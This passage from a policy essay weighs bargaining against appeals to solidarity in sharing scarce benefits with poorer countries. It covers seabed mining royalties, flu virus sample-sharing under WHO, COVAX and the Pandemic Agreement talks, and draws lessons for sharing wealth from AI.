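Rich countries may appear to have promised to share seabed wealth while it was hypothetical, then withdrawn when it became real. A rival explanation is that the scheme was badly designed and mining never became profitable, so nobody's solidarity was tested.

The American licences support the claim that seabed mining was unprofitable. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin still holds two of them. The licence holders did not owe the convention's charges, yet none of them went on to mine commercially, so the charges cannot be the main reason that nobody mined. It is still doubtful that mining would be profitable. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) puts The Metals Company's loss for 2025 at about $320 million, though part of that is an increase in the royalties it expects to owe. When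 the United States auctioned seabed leases off American Samoa in November 2026, only one company bid, and it paid the minimum price. No miner has therefore had any profits to share, so the seabed case cannot show whether rich countries would pay once there were profits.

Bad design explains less of the opposition after 1994, when a new agreement removed most of what Reagan had objected to. Presidents of both parties later supported joining. Some of the remaining opposition was to sharing itself. In 2012 Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, told senators that he opposed a treaty that obliged productive countries to pay royalties to less productive ones. That summer 34 senators said they would vote against the convention, enough to block it. They had several other reasons, including a dislike of international bodies, and a third of the Senate does not represent all Americans. But the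 payments they rejected would have been tiny and far in the future, so weak solidarity can obstruct an agreement even when the expected cost is low.

Supporters of the American permits can also point to delay, and a company that has waited for years has a fair complaint. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, and the Authority missed the deadline. But 46 countries want to postpone mining, largely because they fear it could irreversibly damage the seabed, so much of the delay is not due to unwillingness to share.

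A company mining under an American permit would owe other countries nothing, and delay does not explain why. In 1980 Congress created a small tax on seabed minerals and a trust fund that could make payments under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990 without raising any money. Trump's order asked officials to study whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible, but it did not commit the United States to one. If Congress required companies with American permits to pay poor countries, that would be good evidence that Americans had objected to the Authority and not to sharing.

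## Flu viruses and pandemic vaccines: exchange compared with appeals to solidarity

Vaccines allow a closer comparison of bargaining and solidarity than seabed minerals do, because governments have tried both as ways of getting scarce vaccines to poorer countries. They agreed on a trade for flu vaccines, relied largely on appeals to solidarity for Covid vaccines, and are now trying to combine the two approaches in a treaty.

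### Indonesia's refusal

For decades, countries had sent samples of new flu viruses to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and gave vaccine companies samples for free. Late in 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed most of the Indonesians known to have caught it.

Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces the decision to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected that poor countries gave away their viruses and then could not afford the products made from them.

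In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccines. Indonesia still refused to share its virus samples. In May WHO's members agreed to negotiate a system that would link the sharing of viruses to the sharing of vaccines. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, after withholding samples for most of the year, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

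Indonesia based its case on ownership, because under the Convention on Biological Diversity a country controls the genetic resources in its territory and others need its consent to use them. Fidler doubts that this applies to a dangerous virus. The convention's purpose was to protect plants and animals that people had looked after, whereas H5N1 had spread to Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. The United States argued that withholding samples would break international health rules that were about to take effect. But Fidler thinks these legal arguments might matter less than the fact that Indonesia had the samples and other countries needed them.

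Withholding samples was dangerous because it kept scientists from telling whether the virus was becoming better at infecting people. If it had, Indonesians would probably have been among the first to die. Even so, Peter Horby, an infectious disease researcher quoted in *One world, one health*, thinks the refusal did some good because it forced people to think about sharing the benefits fairly.

### How the flu bargain works

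WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after four years of negotiation. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, when a laboratory in the network sends a potentially pandemic flu virus to a company, it encloses a notice that, in return for using the virus, the company must sign a contract with WHO. WHO records each transfer in a public online system.

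In the model contract that WHO drew up, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two of six commitments:

- Donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line.
- Reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at affordable prices.
- Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs.
- Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices.
- License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms.
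- License its technology to them, or to WHO, free of royalties.

The 10% figures are negotiable between 5% and 20%. A company could also meet the minimum by choosing the two kinds of licence, without promising WHO any doses. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, it goes to binding arbitration.

WHO has signed contracts with 15 makers of vaccines and antivirals. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, these contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses in the first year of a flu pandemic, WHO would receive 440 million, enough to give two doses each to about 6% of people in low- and lower-middle-income countries. This would protect most of the health workers in those countries, but nearly everyone else would have to wait.

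Companies that use the network also contribute a combined $28 million in cash each year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. That is half of the network's running costs in 2010. WHO has collected $350 million and supported preparations in 86 countries. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports that each company's payment depends on its sales of seasonal flu vaccine, and that most manufacturers pay although the contribution is not obligatory.

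Companies have a selfish reason to keep paying, because they rely on WHO's network every year to choose the strains for their seasonal vaccines. Their position resembles the yearly coin toss, in which each party expects to need the other again. The contribution is also tiny compared with worldwide flu vaccine sales of billions of dollars a year.

The promise of vaccines is much larger but untested, because the last flu pandemic began in 2009, two years before the framework existed. In that pandemic, rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and WHO eventually distributed about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst had passed.

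There are good reasons to doubt that the contracts would work as intended in the next pandemic. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* cites a 2019 Milbank Quarterly article for the conclusion that the framework would probably secure virus samples but was highly unlikely to secure the promised benefits. Part of the problem is that a country hands over its virus at the start, while the company owes vaccine months later, when every government wants it. Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, expect export restrictions to get in the way and question whether WHO has enough bargaining power. Some rich countries have also reserved some future production for themselves. Britain, for example, has an *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023) with the vaccine maker Seqirus for pandemic flu.

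Companies may also stop needing samples, which would give them less reason to sign the framework's contracts. The contracts cover physical viruses, but *Navigating the policy landscape* notes that genetic sequence data do not go through the same process. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, before the company had a sample.

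However, the flu bargain helps even countries that had nothing to trade. Malawi, unlike Indonesia, did not have the virus, but WHO would distribute the vaccine according to risk and need, regardless of who had supplied the samples. A bargain between a few parties can therefore benefit many others if its terms are general enough.

### COVAX: insurance for some and aid for others

WHO and two international vaccine organisations, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, launched COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid vaccines for the whole world. Its founders spoke of global solidarity, but their best-known slogan, "no one is safe until everyone is safe", also appealed to self-interest. They planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about 20% of the population of each participating country.

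COVAX was supposed to work as insurance for richer countries. In 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would succeed, so a country that bought only one might end up with nothing. COVAX would invest in many and give every member access to those that worked. A richer country could request doses for 10% to 50% of its people, with a down payment of $1.60 a dose under the standard terms. A country of 10 million that wanted two doses each for a fifth of its people would pay $6.4 million at first and guarantee the rest. Donors would pay most of the cost for 92 poorer countries.

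This design needed less solidarity than a pure aid programme because rich countries would also gain something from it. But they could also insure themselves without COVAX. If each vaccine has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, a country with one contract has a 20% chance of getting one that works, a country with seven has a 79% chance, and a pool of ten has an 89% chance. By the end of 2020 Britain had ordered 357 million doses of seven different vaccines for a population of 67 million. Joining a larger pool would have added little protection, and COVAX aimed to cover every country's most vulnerable people before any country received enough for everyone.

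The European Union supported COVAX and also bought vaccines directly from manufacturers. It offered COVAX €400 million in guarantees in August 2020. The next month it signed the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) with Sanofi and GSK, meant to give people in the EU enough vaccine at a fair price. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the BMJ that by mid-November 2020, countries with 14% of the world's population had reserved just over half of the doses sold in advance.

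Like Baldwin's shopkeepers, these countries thought they could manage better alone. The main risk that COVAX insured against also largely disappeared once trials showed in November 2020 that several vaccines worked.

Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. COVAX made its first delivery to a poorer country, Ghana, eleven weeks later. By the end of 2021 it had delivered about 900 million doses worldwide, less than half its target. About three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose by then, compared with around half in lower-middle-income countries and fewer than a tenth in low-income ones. COVAX closed at the end of 2023, having delivered nearly 2 billion doses.

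### Export bans and late money

COVAX's defenders blame most of its problems on bad luck and late funding. COVAX had relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections rose steeply, India halted most vaccine exports and kept the doses for its own people. UNICEF, which handled deliveries, expected COVAX to be 190 million doses short by the end of June. India did not resume exports to COVAX until November.

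COVAX also had little money when manufacturers were taking their first orders. The United States promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion in May 2020, but COVAX's fund for poorer countries did not reach its initial target of $2 billion until November. In *Financing Vaccine Equity* (2022), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Tristan Reed compared contract and delivery dates and attributed 60% to 75% of the delay in deliveries to low- and middle-income countries to the fact that these countries signed contracts later than rich ones.

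This evidence suggests that COVAX could have done much better with the same goodwill if donors had paid earlier. A standing fund that could place orders on the first day of a pandemic would need no more generosity than donors eventually showed. COVAX faced problems besides supply. Some poor countries lacked the staff and refrigeration to use doses quickly, and by 2022 COVAX had more vaccine than countries were asking for.

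But the defence only partly clears the rich countries. They could find billions for their own orders in May 2020, so the delay in funding COVAX reflected their priorities as well as their procedures. India, a fairly poor country that had supported COVAX, banned vaccine exports, but it was recording about 400,000 infections a day at the peak, and hardly any government would have let the vaccine leave. COVAX had a contract with the manufacturer, but the contract did not bind the Indian government, which controlled exports.

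### An agreement that nobody can sign yet

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to prevent a repeat of this. The agreement (WHO, 2025) lists solidarity with all people and countries among its principles, but its main provision on vaccines is an exchange. Countries would share pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it made them, donating at least half of that and offering the rest at affordable prices. A fixed share was one of developing countries' key requests, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025).

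A share of vaccines as they are produced is worth much more than a place in the queue. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine in 2021. If the new rule had bound every manufacturer, WHO would have received 2.2 billion doses that year, more than COVAX's target, and the donated half alone would have exceeded what COVAX delivered.

The obligation does not exist yet. Negotiators left the details, including the definition of a "participating manufacturer", to an annex on access and benefit sharing. Countries cannot sign the agreement, which will take effect only after 60 ratifications, until WHO's members adopt the annex. The annex was due in May 2026, but that spring negotiators asked for up to another year, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reported. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. WHO's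 *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Negotiators reported significant progress, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* lists three more sessions, in January, February and March.

The main dispute is how firmly to tie the two sides of the exchange together. African governments and an alliance called the Group of Equity want companies to sign binding contracts with WHO before they can see the data. They also want manufacturers to pay a subscription and license their technology. The EU prefers a mixture of routes, including open databases. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calling the "transactional approach" very unsuited to getting good results.

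Indonesia, speaking for the Group of Equity in September 2026, replied that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to. Pakistan, speaking for another group of countries, rejected "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" as a replacement for the link between access and benefits. Both statements appear in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). The experience of COVAX helps explain why poorer countries want contracts.

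These countries' bargaining power will depend largely on how the databases are designed. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. A company that can download a sequence anonymously can make a vaccine without promising anyone a share. But scientists everywhere benefit from open data, and many people could die if a registration system delayed research by even a few weeks.

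Hampton and colleagues want countries to share pathogens as openly as possible, and everyone to have fair access to medicine whether or not their country supplied a sample. They think linking the two encourages countries to withhold samples and makes relations adversarial when a pandemic calls for solidarity. They point out that researchers have already had to develop some vaccines from second-best strains because they could not negotiate access to better ones.

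These drawbacks are real, but separating the issues would leave poorer countries relying on the goodwill that failed them in 2021. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November of that year, without asking for anything in return, and other countries responded with travel bans. Hampton and colleagues offer a better answer, which is to build factories in poorer regions and transfer know-how to them before the next pandemic. A country that can make its own vaccine needs neither bargaining power nor solidarity in a pandemic, although someone has to pay for the factories first.

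### Leverage before and after the exchange

The flu agreement came from bargaining power rather than solidarity. Rich countries and companies needed the virus samples, and $18 million in aid had not been enough to get them. But bargaining alone would not explain why WHO's members agreed to distribute vaccine by need instead of rewarding the countries that had supplied viruses. They may have felt some concern for the poorest, but a general rule also gave every country a reason to keep sharing.

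Solidarity produced an agreement faster than exchange did. COVAX was running within months, whereas the flu framework took four years and the pandemic annex has already missed its first deadline. Speed would matter for AI if a few companies became extremely rich quickly.

Payment is harder for both. Companies have kept paying the flu contribution because it is small and they need the network every year. In a pandemic they would already have the virus, so poorer countries could withhold little except samples of new variants. The contracts would then depend on courts, arbitrators and the governments of the countries where the factories are. The Pandemic Agreement recognises that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, but it does not forbid export bans. After two years, a country can also give notice to leave. The BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding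 pandemic treaty* reported that the United States, home to some of the largest vaccine makers, would not be bound by the agreement.

Bargaining power therefore works best when the payer will need something again. Poorer countries have several things that AI developers want, but few are like a sample of a new virus, which may be available from only one country. Developers continually need the minerals and low-paid labour that Sahebi and Formosa describe, but they can often buy them elsewhere, and the mine owners or contractors who sell them may have no interest in seeking a share of AI profits for everyone. Writing and other data give less leverage once a company has copied them, as with a published genome, though developers will want new material and legal permission to use it.

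Access to customers looks more promising. A government can withdraw it at any time, and Wiaterek and Snoeij's example of India shows that at least one fairly poor country has a market that AI companies would not want to lose. Bargaining power is also unequal in health negotiations, where Brazil's public investment in making medicines gives it a stronger position than most, according to *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations*. India could use its market to get cheap AI services and investment for Indians alone. Malawi would gain only if India and other large countries demanded terms that covered everyone, as the flu framework does, which would mean giving up some of what they could have won for themselves.
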